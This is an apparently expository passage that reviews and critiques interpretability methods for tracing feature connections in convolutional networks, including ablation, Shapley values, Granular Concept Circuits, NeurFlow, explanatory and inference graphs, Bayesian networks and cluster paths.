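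An unnatural combination of activations can make a test misleading when it switches on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small ReLU circuit that separates two classes, A and B. They added the average difference between the classes to the activations of a class B example. The circuit then classified the example as A, but it did so through a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class. When they moved the altered activations back into the natural range for class A, the unit switched off and the circuit no longer classified the example as A. The first result is therefore weak evidence about how the circuit normally works, even though it is what someone testing that direction would hope to see. Other unnatural changes are harmless, such as those in directions that the next layer's weights map to zero, so unnatural activations don't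 by themselves invalidate an ablation.

Part of an ablation's effect can come from the replacement value rather than from the loss of the feature. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, in which the new value misleads the rest of the model. They search for the constant that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the input, so any further damage from zero, the average or a random value must be spoofing. They tested the language model GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average and 17.7% as much as another input's value, so most of the apparent importance came from the replacement. These percentages may not hold for the channels of an image classifier,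 but they are a good reason to repeat an ablation with more than one replacement before trusting a connection.

### Joint and interchangeable causes

Single ablations give misleading scores in the example network, even though zero is a natural value for every feature. Removing either a1 or a2 lowers b by 1, but so does removing both, so the two scores add up to twice the activation they are meant to explain. For c, removing either input alone changes nothing, while removing both lowers it by 1. The scores therefore add up to 0, and neither cause appears in the graph.

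Mueller compares the second case to a stock example from philosophy, in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if one of them had not thrown, so neither throw made a difference on its own. He argues that tests of single components systematically miss such causes, and that this is a practical concern because redundancy in the networks is well documented. He concedes that nobody had yet shown a true case of this in a large language model, where several causes of one outcome usually add up and each has a measurable effect.

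In a convolutional network, the risk depends on how much computation lies between the two layers. Across one convolution and one ReLU, two inputs with positive weights can't be interchangeable in the way that a1 and a2 are for c, because the OR in c requires a second ReLU. The slope of a ReLU never falls as its input rises, so each input adds at least as much alongside the other as it would alone. The individual scores therefore sum to at least the joint effect, and the error to expect is double counting. A method that treats a whole block of ResNet-50 as one step crosses three convolutions and can make both errors.

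One remedy is to test by both removal and restoration. Removal starts with all features on and switches one off. Restoration starts with all of them off and switches one back on. Restoring a1 alone leaves b at 0 but raises c to 1, the reverse of what removal shows. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, build a search on this difference. They describe connections as AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER gate sums its inputs. Removal finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and restoration finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. A connection found only by removal therefore belongs to an AND gate, one found only by restoration to an OR gate, and one found by both to an ADDER gate.

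Chen and colleagues also explain why repeated searches can return different graphs. Many searches try removing connections one at a time and make a removal permanent if it does no harm. On c, such a search removes whichever input it tries first and must then keep the other.

Testing both by switching off one input and by restoring one input can still miss real connections. Suppose a later feature activates only when at least two of its three inputs are on. Switching one off leaves two, so the feature stays active, and restoring one when all three are off isn't enough to activate it. All three inputs therefore score 0 in both tests.

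### Shapley values

To handle every case of this kind, a method has to test groups of features. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does so by switching the features on one at a time in every possible order:

Shapley value of a feature = average, over all orders, of the rise in the later activation when that feature joins

Whichever of a1 and a2 is added second produces the full increase of 1 in b, while whichever is added first does so in c. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so a1 and a2 each score 0.5 for both later features, and a3 scores 0. For a later feature that needs any two of the three inputs, each input scores one third.

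The scores always add up to the joint effect of all the features. Ghorbani and Zou point out that the Shapley value is the only way to divide this total that also satisfies three conditions. A feature that never changes the quantity being explained scores 0. Two features that are interchangeable in every combination score the same. When the quantity being explained is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

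With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the removal score and the restoration score. Averaging corrects the total, but it discards the difference between the two scores, which distinguished the AND from the OR. The table gives the scores for a1 on the hardest image; a2 has the same scores.

| Method | Score for b (AND) | Score for c (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 0 |
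| Removing one input | 1 | 0 |
| Restoring one input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because n features have 2ⁿ combinations to run. That is 8 for three features, about a million for twenty, and more than 10¹⁵⁴ for a layer of 512 channels. In practice, researchers sample random orders of the features instead. *Shap-CAM* (2022) explains that m samples require on the order of m × n evaluations, so 100 random orders of 512 channels would take about 51,200 runs for one image.

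Ghorbani and Zou reduced the number of samples needed by concentrating on filters that might be among the most important. On SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples to estimate a filter's value reliably, while their method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. They then scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by their contribution to accuracy. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

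That is strong evidence that the scores identify important filters, although they measure contributions to the whole network, not connections between pairs of features. The same formula would work for connections, but many of the combinations it averages over have most of the features off, and sampling doesn't fix this. Ghorbani and Zou found that the network's performance collapses in such states, and they skip them to save time. These states are also the least like anything an image produces, so a Shapley value divides the total fairly but depends heavily on artificial activity.

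### Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon and colleagues accept that testing all combinations would be more complete, but rule it out because of the cost. Their method, Granular Concept Circuits, removes one channel at a time as a first approximation. It sets an earlier channel to zero and records how far each channel in the next layer falls:

raw score = max(0, later activation − later activation with the earlier channel at zero)

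Neuron Sensitivity Score = raw score ÷ sum of the raw scores

Kwon and colleagues want to keep only positive relationships, so the maximum sets negative scores to zero. The sum appears to run over the later channels, because the search compares all the later channels that one earlier channel might feed. If so, the score is the share of the earlier channel's total positive influence that goes to a particular later channel, not the share of the later channel's activation that comes from the earlier one. Suppose one earlier channel raises a single later channel by 0.01, and another raises ten later channels by 5 each. The first gets one edge with a score of 1, and the second gets ten edges with scores of 0.1. Thick lines into a car detector therefore may not come from the features that contribute most to it.

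A connection also has to pass a second test, the Semantic Flow Score:

Semantic Flow Score = number of top images the two channels share ÷ number of top images of the earlier channel

A channel's top images are those in the dataset that activate it most strongly. If two channels have 50 top images each and share 10 of them, the score is 0.2.

Each test needs a threshold. For sensitivity, Kwon and colleagues use peaks over threshold, a statistical technique for extreme values. It models the scores above a chosen percentile and picks out those that are exceptionally large. They recommend a percentile between 90 and 95. For overlap, the threshold is the average score of all the channels in the later layer.

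The search starts from a single image. Its roots are the channels whose activation on that image ranks in the top 1% across the dataset. From each root, the search adds every channel in the next layer that passes both tests, then continues from the new channels until no more connections qualify. Each root yields its own circuit. A photo labelled "scoreboard" produced 17 circuits, including ones that the researchers describe as sky, flags and a clock. Comparing circuits across images showed that tanks, minibuses and moving vans share one for wheels.

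The search runs forward, so it shows what a feature influences in later layers. Someone who wants to know which earlier features contribute to a car detector would have to find every circuit that reaches it, and would still miss any contributor that wasn't active enough to be a root or part of another root's circuit.

### Testing the circuits

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet images and zeroed all the channels in each image's circuits. They compared this with zeroing the same number of channels chosen at random, or chosen only from outside the circuits. The table shows the average logit, the raw score that a classifier turns into a probability.

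| Network | Nothing zeroed | Circuit channels zeroed | Random channels zeroed | Channels outside the circuits zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain channels that matter, though the margin over random channels is small in MobileNetV3. But the comparison favours the method because the roots are among the most active channels for the image, while many random channels are nearly silent, so zeroing them changes almost nothing. Equally active channels would be a fairer comparison. Rajaram and colleagues included that kind of control when they blocked circuits for single objects.

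The test also doesn't show that the edges are right, because zeroing a set of channels has the same effect however they are connected in the diagram. In the supplement, Kwon and colleagues report that lowering the percentile from 95 to 60, which admits more connections, left the drop in the logit largely unchanged. They suggest that a given image engages only a small part of the network. Alternatively, zeroing the roots and their closest connections may cause most of the drop, with the choice of later edges mattering little.

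Kwon and colleagues tested edges in the last block of ResNet-50 by removing or inserting them in order of sensitivity. Removing the top edges lowered performance and inserting them raised it. The gradient-based method of Rajaram and colleagues produced slightly steeper curves, so its ranking was, if anything, a little better. Kwon and colleagues answer that their method has a different purpose, to separate the patterns in an image. That is a fair defence of the circuits, but it leaves little reason to think that zeroing channels gives more accurate edges than a gradient, which takes less computation.

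In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse patterns than the Visual Concept Connectome. These answers reflect how plausible the explanations seemed, and they are what one would expect from a method that discards connections between channels with dissimilar pictures.

The method helped to explain why ResNet-50 had labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit whose example images resembled soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, and so did doubling the activations in a circuit of schipperke-like patterns.

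### Inhibition hidden by the clipping

An inhibitory channel lowers the activation of a later channel, so zeroing it makes the later activation rise. The raw score is then negative, and clipping turns it into 0, the same score as for a channel with no connection. In the curve detectors of InceptionV1, clipping would erase the negative connections from small curves that face the wrong way, which help the detectors tell orientations apart.

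Inhibition is common enough for this to matter. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied "encoded absences", where a channel is more active because some pattern is absent. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activate it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch, drawn from those that activate the channel least, into a random corner of each image. These patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94 in VGG-19 and from 0.18 to 0.03 in ResNet-50. Random patches lowered it only to 2.68 and 0.16, respectively.

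The random patches show that damage to the picture alone doesn't explain the drop. The experiment doesn't identify which earlier channels carry the inhibition, but a suppressing signal must reach the later channel, and a graph with only positive edges can't show it. In several cases the suppressing patterns came from a similar class. For example, a channel that helps ResNet-50 recognise Border collies responds less when features of a Leonberger, another dog breed, are present.

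Keeping the negative scores would only partly solve the problem. In a photo of a Border collie, the Leonberger features are already absent, so setting them to zero changes nothing and they score 0 with or without clipping. The inhibition shows up only in images that contain the inhibiting pattern. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend explaining a class with images from other classes as well as its own. A graph built from a single image, as in Granular Concept Circuits, will tend to omit inhibiting features that are absent from that image.

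### Dependencies discarded by the overlap filter

Kwon and colleagues say they use the overlap filter because the network's non-linearity can produce a high sensitivity score between unrelated channels. They write that such links "risk misrepresenting the actual node relationships". They also want circuits that people can interpret.

Zeroing a channel can create artificial activity, which might produce a high score. Comparing the images that most strongly activate each channel doesn't detect this activity. If zeroing a channel changes a later channel under realistic conditions, the later one depends on it, whether or not the two respond to similar images.

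Combining earlier features into a new one tends to reduce the overlap in top images. A wheel detector may respond most strongly to close-ups of bicycle wheels and a car detector to whole cars seen from the side. They could share hardly any top images even if the car detector couldn't work without the wheel detector. By contrast, a "blue texture" channel that feeds a slightly more specific "blue texture" channel passes the filter easily. The filter is therefore more likely to keep chains in which a pattern is gradually refined than chains in which different patterns combine. Many of the published circuits look like refinements, such as one that runs from broad blue tones to blue scales and then to decorative blue objects. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the filter rather than the network.

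Polysemantic channels cause another difficulty. For example, one ResNet-50 channel responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. If clocks fill its list of top images, an earlier channel that drives its response to cauliflowers will share few images with it, and the filter may remove a real connection. Kwon and colleagues warn in their supplement that a high threshold could remove valid connections in models with polysemantic channels, and they use the average as a compromise. But unless all the scores are equal, some channels will fall below the average, however strongly they depend on the earlier one. Showing the discarded connections separately and testing what happens when they are cut would be more informative.

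### NeurFlow

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) work backwards from a class and look for sets of channels instead of single ones. They describe a channel by the 50 image patches that activate it most, taken from whole images and smaller crops. They define a channel's core concept neurons as the set of earlier channels, up to a fixed size, whose removal most changes that channel's list of patches.

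This definition takes joint causes into account because it removes the whole set at once. But there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose 16 channels from a layer of 512, so Cao and colleagues can't search for the best set directly. Instead, they score every earlier channel with integrated gradients over the 50 patches and keep the 16 with the largest absolute scores, which can include inhibitory channels. So although NeurFlow defines importance by ablating channels together, it selects them by their individual gradient scores.

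Next, the method divides each channel's 50 patches into clusters, according to the average activations they produce in the preceding layer. A channel for clocks and cauliflowers should have a cluster for each and can receive different edges for the two. The weight of an edge is

edge weight = importance of the earlier channel for the cluster ÷ sum of the absolute importances of all the core channels

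This makes the weight a share of the later channel's input, which is closer to what a tracing method should measure than the outgoing share in Granular Concept Circuits.

Cao and colleagues argue that a network identifies a pattern through a group of channels, since any one channel may be ambiguous. Earlier channels form a group when some of their patch clusters are similar, and the interaction between two groups is the sum of the edge weights between their members. This sum can hide interactions because positive and negative weights cancel. For example, an excitatory edge of 0.3 and an inhibitory edge of −0.3 add up to zero, the same score as no interaction.

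Cao and colleagues tested their selected sets in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) against random sets of the same size, with 15,000 comparisons per layer. On average, removing the selected channels changed the list of patches more than removing random ones in every layer, and the few random sets that had a larger effect did so by negligible amounts. Random sets are a weak baseline. A stronger one is to choose the earlier channels with the largest weights, which is close to how Olah and colleagues worked by hand. Compared with this baseline, removing their selected channels left a smaller proportion of the patches on the list, by 0.082 in ResNet-50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet. Out of 50 patches, that is a difference of about four in ResNet-50 and less than one in GoogLeNet.

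A change in the list of top patches is also an odd way to measure damage. If removing an earlier channel halves the later activation on every patch, the list stays the same. But a tiny effect can reshuffle the list if many patches have similar activations.

The effect on the network's accuracy was larger. In one of the last layers of GoogLeNet, masking the core channels reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking random channels had little effect. When Cao and colleagues kept 20 or 24 channels for each target channel in the later layer and masked the rest, accuracy hardly fell in most layers. Sixteen per target were enough for ResNet-50, where raising the number to 24 made almost no difference, but not always for GoogLeNet, where it raised accuracy by 25% in the most demanding test.

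NeurFlow also helped explain why ResNet-50 labels some pictures without bees as "bee". Two of the groups it found correspond to pink petals and green backgrounds. Masking either group changed the predictions so much that the network no longer chose "bee", while masking random channels had a negligible effect. This supports earlier work's claim that the network relies on the surroundings of bees, which was based only on words that recur in image captions.

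To check the edge scores, Cao and colleagues removed random sets of between 1 and 50 earlier channels. They compared the damage to the later channel's list of patches with the sum of the removed channels' absolute scores. For single channels, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet-50. The correlation fell as the sets grew. Some of that decline may be statistical, since the totals for large random sets resemble one another. But we would also expect a decline if some channels act jointly and others can replace each other, because the effect of removing a set is then not the sum of the effects of removing each channel alone.

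## Statistical models of which features occur together across layers

Gradients and ablations both use the network's equations, but a statistical model can be built from recorded activity alone. Researchers run many images through the network without changing it, store the activations at several layers, and fit a probability model to them. In the resulting graph, an edge joins an earlier feature to a later one if the two tend to occur together.

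Modelling which features occur together avoids the artificial states that make ablations hard to interpret, and it summarises thousands of images at once. But features can occur together for many reasons, as the wheel and the inert road feature do in the small example network.

### Explanatory graphs

The explanatory graph is an early model of this kind. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) aim to give each part that a polysemantic channel responds to, such as a horse's head or its neck, a separate node without anyone having to label the parts.

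A channel's activation map usually has several peaks, some marking object parts and others noise. The method treats the map as a scatter of points, with more points where the activation is higher, and fits a mixture model to it. A mixture model assumes that each point came from one of a fixed number of sources and estimates where those sources are. Each source is a part pattern, except for one extra source that accounts for the noise. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues use four of the higher convolutional layers and allow 20 or 40 patterns per channel.

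The horse may stand anywhere in the picture, so the model describes a pattern's position relative to patterns in the layer above:

expected position of the lower pattern = position of the upper pattern in this image + usual displacement between the two

Each lower-layer pattern is linked to 15 upper-layer patterns. A point is more probable under the lower pattern if it lies close to the positions these 15 predict. The algorithm starts at the top layer and works down. In each layer, it alternates between adjusting the positions and choosing the 15 links that best fit the recorded activations.

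An edge therefore means that two patterns keep roughly the same distance and direction from each other across images. An extended version, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), also describes the edges as encoding which patterns activate together and how they are positioned relative to each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lower patterns can be seen as parts of the upper ones, but anatomy alone could produce such an edge. A horse's ear stays in about the same place relative to its muzzle whether or not the network uses the ear to detect the muzzle.

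The fit doesn't use the network's weights, and nothing in the formula limits a link to the receptive field. In the VGG-16 graph, a single 3-by-3 convolution separates the top two layers, so a value in the upper layer can depend only on values in the lower layer that are at most one position away, or 16 pixels in the image. The fit could still link two patterns 60 pixels apart if their displacement is stable.

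The experiments tested the nodes. People counted how many of a pattern's best matches showed the same body part, and the matches were more consistent for patterns than for whole channels. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the distance between a pattern and landmarks on a bird (head, back and tail) varied from image to image. In VGG-16 the variation was 0.064 of the image diagonal for patterns, compared with 0.140 for whole channels. Some of this advantage is expected because the method selects patterns for their stable positions.

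A third experiment is more convincing because Zhang and colleagues used the patterns for a new task, locating birds' heads with only three annotated heads per category. The normalised error was 0.086, compared with 0.233 for the best of nine other methods they list for that dataset. The patterns are evidently good detectors of animal parts, but none of the experiments tested whether a lower pattern contributes to the upper patterns it is linked to.

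### Inference graphs

In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) go further by attaching a probability to every connection. They start with spatial columns, each of which lists the activations of all channels at one position in a layer's activation maps. A 28-by-28 layer with 512 channels gives 784 columns per image, each with 512 numbers.

Konforti and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture model to these columns. Each component represents a cluster of similar columns with its own centre and spread, and all positions share the same components. They call the components visual words and use them as the features of the graph, assigning each position to the most probable one. In VGG-16 they used from 100 features in the lowest modelled layer to 1,500 in the highest. Their graphics card didn't have enough memory for the number of features needed to cover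 all of ImageNet, so they built separate models, each covering one class and the classes that the network confuses it with.

The mixture can be fitted generatively or discriminatively, and neither method changes the network. The generative version maximises the probability of the recorded columns. The discriminative version counts how often each feature occurs in an image, feeds the counts to a linear classifier, and adjusts the mixture until the classifier predicts the image's label well. Konforti and colleagues chose the discriminative version for their graphs because it gave lower classification errors. This choice can reduce faithfulness, because the features may come to emphasise distinctions that help the added classifier, whether or not the network's later layers use them.

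To connect two layers, the method goes through a set of validation images and counts how often each later feature s occurs with each earlier feature t in its receptive field. Dividing by the total for s gives a transition probability:

P(t | s) = count of s with t in its field ÷ count of s with any feature in its field

This is the probability that a randomly chosen position in the field of s contains t. It averages over the field, so a wheel below counts the same as a wheel above. Konforti and colleagues considered a separate probability for each position but rejected it because it would need too many parameters. They do draw a small heatmap on each edge to show where in the field the earlier feature usually lies.

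Fully connected networks have no spatial positions, so a simpler model can use one cluster to describe the activity of an entire layer. The clusters form a hidden Markov model, a chain in which each state depends only on the one before it. A standard algorithm finds the most probable sequence of clusters for an image. In one example, a car with an unusual rear was classified as a truck. Its sequence passed through a layer where cars and trucks still shared a cluster, then entered a cluster of trucks and stayed in truck clusters until the output.

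### Deriving the connection score

A graph with thousands of features is too large to read, so Konforti and colleagues select the earlier features that best explain each later one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a later feature s, given everything in its receptive field, is

P(s | field) = P(field | s) × P(s) ÷ P(field)

The number of possible fields is far too large for anyone to estimate these probabilities directly. They therefore make two assumptions. In the numerator, they treat the features at different positions as independent of one another once s is known. In the denominator, they treat them as independent in general. Each probability of the whole field then becomes a product over positions, and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

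log P(s | field) ≈ log P(s) + sum over positions of log [P(feature at that position | s) ÷ P(feature at that position)]

Positions with the same feature add the same amount, so they can be grouped. The share that belongs to an earlier feature t is its connection score:

connection score = number of positions in the field with t × log [P(t | s) ÷ P(t)]

The logarithm is positive if t is more common around s than elsewhere, zero if it is equally common, and negative if it is rarer. A feature can score highly by being distinctive or by filling much of the field.

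The graph starts from the predicted class. The method adds up the scores over all the images being explained, keeps the highest-scoring features in the layer below (three per layer in the published VGG-16 graphs), and then looks for the features that best explain those, continuing down to the lowest modelled layer. Arrows appear only where the logarithm is positive, so the graphs, like Granular Concept Circuits, leave out inhibition.

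The ratio inside the logarithm is symmetric. P(t | s) ÷ P(t) equals P(s | t) ÷ P(s), so the data would support an arrow from s to t as well as one from t to s. The direction of the arrows comes entirely from the order of the layers. That order is correct, but we can't infer from it which earlier features a later one uses.

### When neighbouring positions repeat the same evidence

The independence assumptions fail badly in ordinary photographs because neighbouring columns take input from overlapping parts of the image, and a patch of grass usually covers many columns. The score counts each of these positions as new evidence.

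Suppose that "grass" occurs at 20% of positions in general and at 40% of positions around a certain later feature, which has a probability of 1%. Suppose also that grass always covers either all nine positions in the field or none, so one position contains all the information. Seeing grass then doubles the probability of the later feature, from 1% to 2%. The formula instead doubles it nine times, which gives a probability of 512%.

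Besides producing an impossible probability, the calculation distorts the ranking of the earlier features, which is all the method uses. Large, uniform patterns gain far more than small ones. In the example, grass scores 9 × ln 2 = 6.2. An eye that fills one position and is ten times as common around the later feature as elsewhere scores only ln 10 = 2.3, although it is much stronger evidence.

The fields can be larger than this in VGG-16, where Konforti and colleagues model the first convolution in each of four blocks. Between two of the deeper blocks, a field covers 10 by 10 positions, and for the final classification it covers the entire map. Each earlier position also lies in the fields of several neighbouring later positions, so the score may count it many times. The published graphs contain a lot of grass, vegetation, sand and road. The network may rely on these textures, but the score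 would favour them even if it did not.

### The score on the example network

Using a single position isolates the difference between occurring together and contributing, because there are no neighbours to repeat the evidence. An inference graph allows only one feature per position, so this example gives a1, a2 and a3 separate yes-or-no variables and counts each once. The score for an active earlier feature is then the logarithm of how much more often it is present when the later feature is active.

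Each earlier feature is present on half of the images. Whenever b is active, a1 must be present, so a1 scores ln(1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.69. The road, a3, is present on 90% of the images with a wheel, so it scores ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59. The table also gives the scores for c. The scores for a2 are the same as for a1.

| Earlier feature | Present when b is active | Score for b | Present when c is active | Score for c |
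|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (wheel) | 100% | 0.69 | 67% | 0.29 |
| a3 (road) | 90% | 0.59 | 63% | 0.24 |

The road gets more than 80% of the wheel's score in both cases, although removing it would change nothing. Adding more images wouldn't help, because these values are exact. A higher threshold would help only if it fell in the narrow gap between the two scores.

The score for a3 also depends on the choice of images, even when the network stays the same. If the collection included enough cars in showrooms and roads without cars to make a1 and a3 independent, a3 would score 0, which is correct. If wheels and roads always appeared together, a3 would score the same as a1.

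The independence assumption fails here too. On an image where all three earlier features are present, b is certain to be active, so its probability should be 1. The formula multiplies b's overall probability of 0.25 by 2 for a1, by 2 for a2 and by 1.8 for a3, which gives 1.8. The result is too high because the first two factors already bring it to 1, and the factor for a3 counts evidence already included in the factor for a1.

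Unlike some of the gradient scores, the log-ratio can give an input different scores for an AND and an OR. Integrated gradients gave a1 a score of 0.5 for both, while the log-ratio gives it 0.69 for the AND and 0.29 for the OR. Its scores can differ because it uses many images, including those with only one of the two inputs. However, the difference doesn't reliably show whether c computes an AND or an OR. If windows appeared on only 1% of images, a1 would be present almost every time c was active, and its score for the OR would rise to 0.68.

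### What Konforti and colleagues measured

In their main quantitative test, Konforti and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary, the set of features in a layer. They trained a linear classifier on the feature counts from one layer at a time in ResNet20, a small network that sorts images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Larger dictionaries gave lower errors in every layer except the last, where 50 features were enough to come close to the network's own error of 8.8%.

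So the features retain much of the information needed to recognise an object. But the classifier uses features from only one layer and not the transition probabilities, so its errors don't show whether the connections between layers are accurate.

Comparing the centres of the clusters within each layer showed that, in the fully connected network, clusters for the same class became more alike in the later layers. In the convolutional network, they stayed diverse up to the top layer, which suggests that classification depends on several different local patterns appearing together.

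The evidence for the connections consists of example graphs. In the graph for "pineapple" in VGG-16, the class leads back to features that the researchers describe as a grassy head, a pineapple body and a rough texture with a round lower edge. The grassy head leads back to vegetation and then to green textures and diagonal lines. For a pineapple photo that the network misclassified as a swing, the most influential features were a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage.

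In the supplement, Konforti and colleagues describe further examples in causal terms. In one, the network labelled a tractor as a snowplow, and the graph contained mostly pale blue, grey and white backgrounds. They conclude that the network recognises snowplows primarily by background colour. This is a reasonable guess, and they could have tested it by changing the background colour, much as Cheng and colleagues covered the dog's ear.

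*SIGN* (2023), a journal extension of the method, keeps the Gaussian mixtures, the transition probabilities and the selection by maximum likelihood. Its abstract adds that fully connected networks concentrate memorisation in a single middle layer, and that the activity of columns in the top layers of convolutional networks is highly local. It reports no experiment that changes an earlier feature to check whether the later one responds as the graph predicts.

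### A Bayesian network over hidden features

The road scores so high partly because earlier features are scored one at a time. A model that scores them together can do better, because once we know whether a wheel and a window are present, the road adds no information about b.

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, use a Bayesian network to model which features occur together across layers. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Berthier and colleagues reduce each layer to a few features, which are directions across its neurons, and divide each feature's range into intervals. The table for a later feature then gives the probability of each of its intervals for every combination of intervals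 in the previous layer.

These tables grow quickly with the number of earlier features. With four intervals per feature, five earlier features have 1,024 combinations and eight have 65,536, more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in the experiments. The model is therefore practical only with a handful of features per layer. Berthier and colleagues also connect every feature to every feature in the next layer and use the tables to represent how strong the dependence is, so the model doesn't discover any edges.

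They describe two kinds of query. "Evidential reasoning" starts from an output and asks which earlier features become more likely. "Causal reasoning" starts from an earlier feature and asks how its value affects later features or the output. Despite the name, a causal query in their sense conditions on the feature's value as if it had been observed, rather than setting it in the network as do(x) would.

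In the example network, the two operations give different results. Feature b is active on 45% of images with a road and 5% of images without one. Switching a3 by hand leaves b active on 25% of images, whether a3 is on or off.

The Bayesian network doesn't make this mistake for features in the first modelled layer. These features have no arrows pointing to them, and the model treats them as independent of each other, so observing one doesn't change the probabilities of the rest. Conditioning on one therefore gives the same answer as an intervention within the model. If a1, a2 and a3 were all in the first layer, the table for b would show that the road makes no difference, and the query would return the correct 25%.

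For features in later layers, observing that a feature is active can have different implications from setting it to be active. Suppose a further layer contains a feature whose only input is b. Observing that c is active makes it more likely that wheels and windows are present, which raises the probability of b from 25% to 33% and makes the feature that b feeds more likely too. Setting c to 1 in the network would change neither probability.

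Even in the first layer, the model must keep the right features to get the correct answer. Berthier and colleagues use principal component analysis, among other techniques, to find the directions along which the activations vary most. In the example network, the largest component is the sum of a1 and a3, because they usually agree, and it accounts for 60% of the variation. a2 accounts for 33%, and the difference between a1 and a3 accounts for 7%.

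Keeping only two components discards the only one that separates the wheel from the road. Adding a road to an image with neither then raises the model's probability for b from 0 to 25%, although b stays inactive in the network. Berthier and colleagues reduce layers with dozens or thousands of neurons to a few features, so they very likely lose distinctions of this kind sometimes.

Their experiments used the model for a different purpose, to measure how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network and to generate new images that fill the gaps. A low entry in a table marks a combination of features that the test images rarely produce. On two small digit classifiers, the method generated new tests, including some that the network misclassified. This is a sensible use of the model, and it doesn't require the tables to describe what would happen under an intervention.

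### Cluster paths

The simplest statistical summary assigns each layer's entire activity to one cluster and lists the clusters in order. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) found that inputs of the same class follow a few of these sequences, which they called decision paths. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) extended the idea and added ways to measure the paths' quality.

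Kroeger and Bindschaedler record the activations for the training images and divide each selected layer's activations into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every item to the nearest of k centres. A new image then gets a path such as 2→5→1 if it was closest to cluster 2 in the first selected layer, 5 in the next and 1 in the last. A path applies to the whole image, so it can't separate a wheel from a window in the same picture. They also leave out the early convolutional layers, which they regard as feature extractors, and concentrate on the layers closest to the classification. The path therefore leaves out much of the build-up from curves to wheels to cars.

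To measure what they call faithfulness, they train a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) to predict the network's output from the path alone. The measure is surrogate agreement, the share of images on which the forest and the network give the same answer. The table shows results for a convolutional network that sorts celebrity photos into five hair categories, such as blond, grey and bald.

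| Information given to the forest | Clusters in the final layer | Surrogate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 5 | 71% |
| Intermediate layers only | – | 78% |
| Full path | 5 | 81% |
| Full path | 10 | 88% |
| Full path | 15 | about 90% |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler take the rise from 71% to 81% as evidence that the intermediate layers provide context about the network's decisions, but the intermediate clusters may only be recovering information lost by clustering the final layer. That layer is the output layer, so its exact activations determine the answer and would give 100% agreement. Reducing them to one of five clusters discards some of that information. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler used more clusters in the final layer, agreement rose further without any change to the intermediate ones.

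### Why agreement doesn't establish that the path was used

Every layer of a network responds to the same image, so a layer's activity can predict the output without contributing to it. In the example network, suppose we predict that b is active exactly when there is a window and a road. This rule is wrong only when there is a window and a3 differs from a1, which happens on 5% of images. Its surrogate agreement is therefore 95%, higher than any figure in the table, even though the road has no influence on b.

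Agreement also needs a baseline. A rule that always predicts b is inactive agrees with the network on 75% of the example images. For the hair classifier, the baseline is the share of photos that it puts in its most common category.

Another experiment by Kroeger and Bindschaedler shows that agreement can reveal little about the individual steps. They trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs and added a coloured patch to most of the images, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network learned to use the patch. Its accuracy was 96.5% with the patches in place and 54% when the colours were random. They then built paths from four layers.

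| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed colours |

The paths clearly separate the patch colours, and we know independently that the network relies on the patch because randomising its colour sharply reduced accuracy. This is better evidence than the agreement scores, but it comes from changing the images, and the paths only describe the result.

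The first three entries of these paths are either 0→1→1 or 1→0→0, so any one of them determines the other two. A forest would reach the same agreement using any one of the three layers. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the network needed the particular cluster in the second layer to reach the one in the third.

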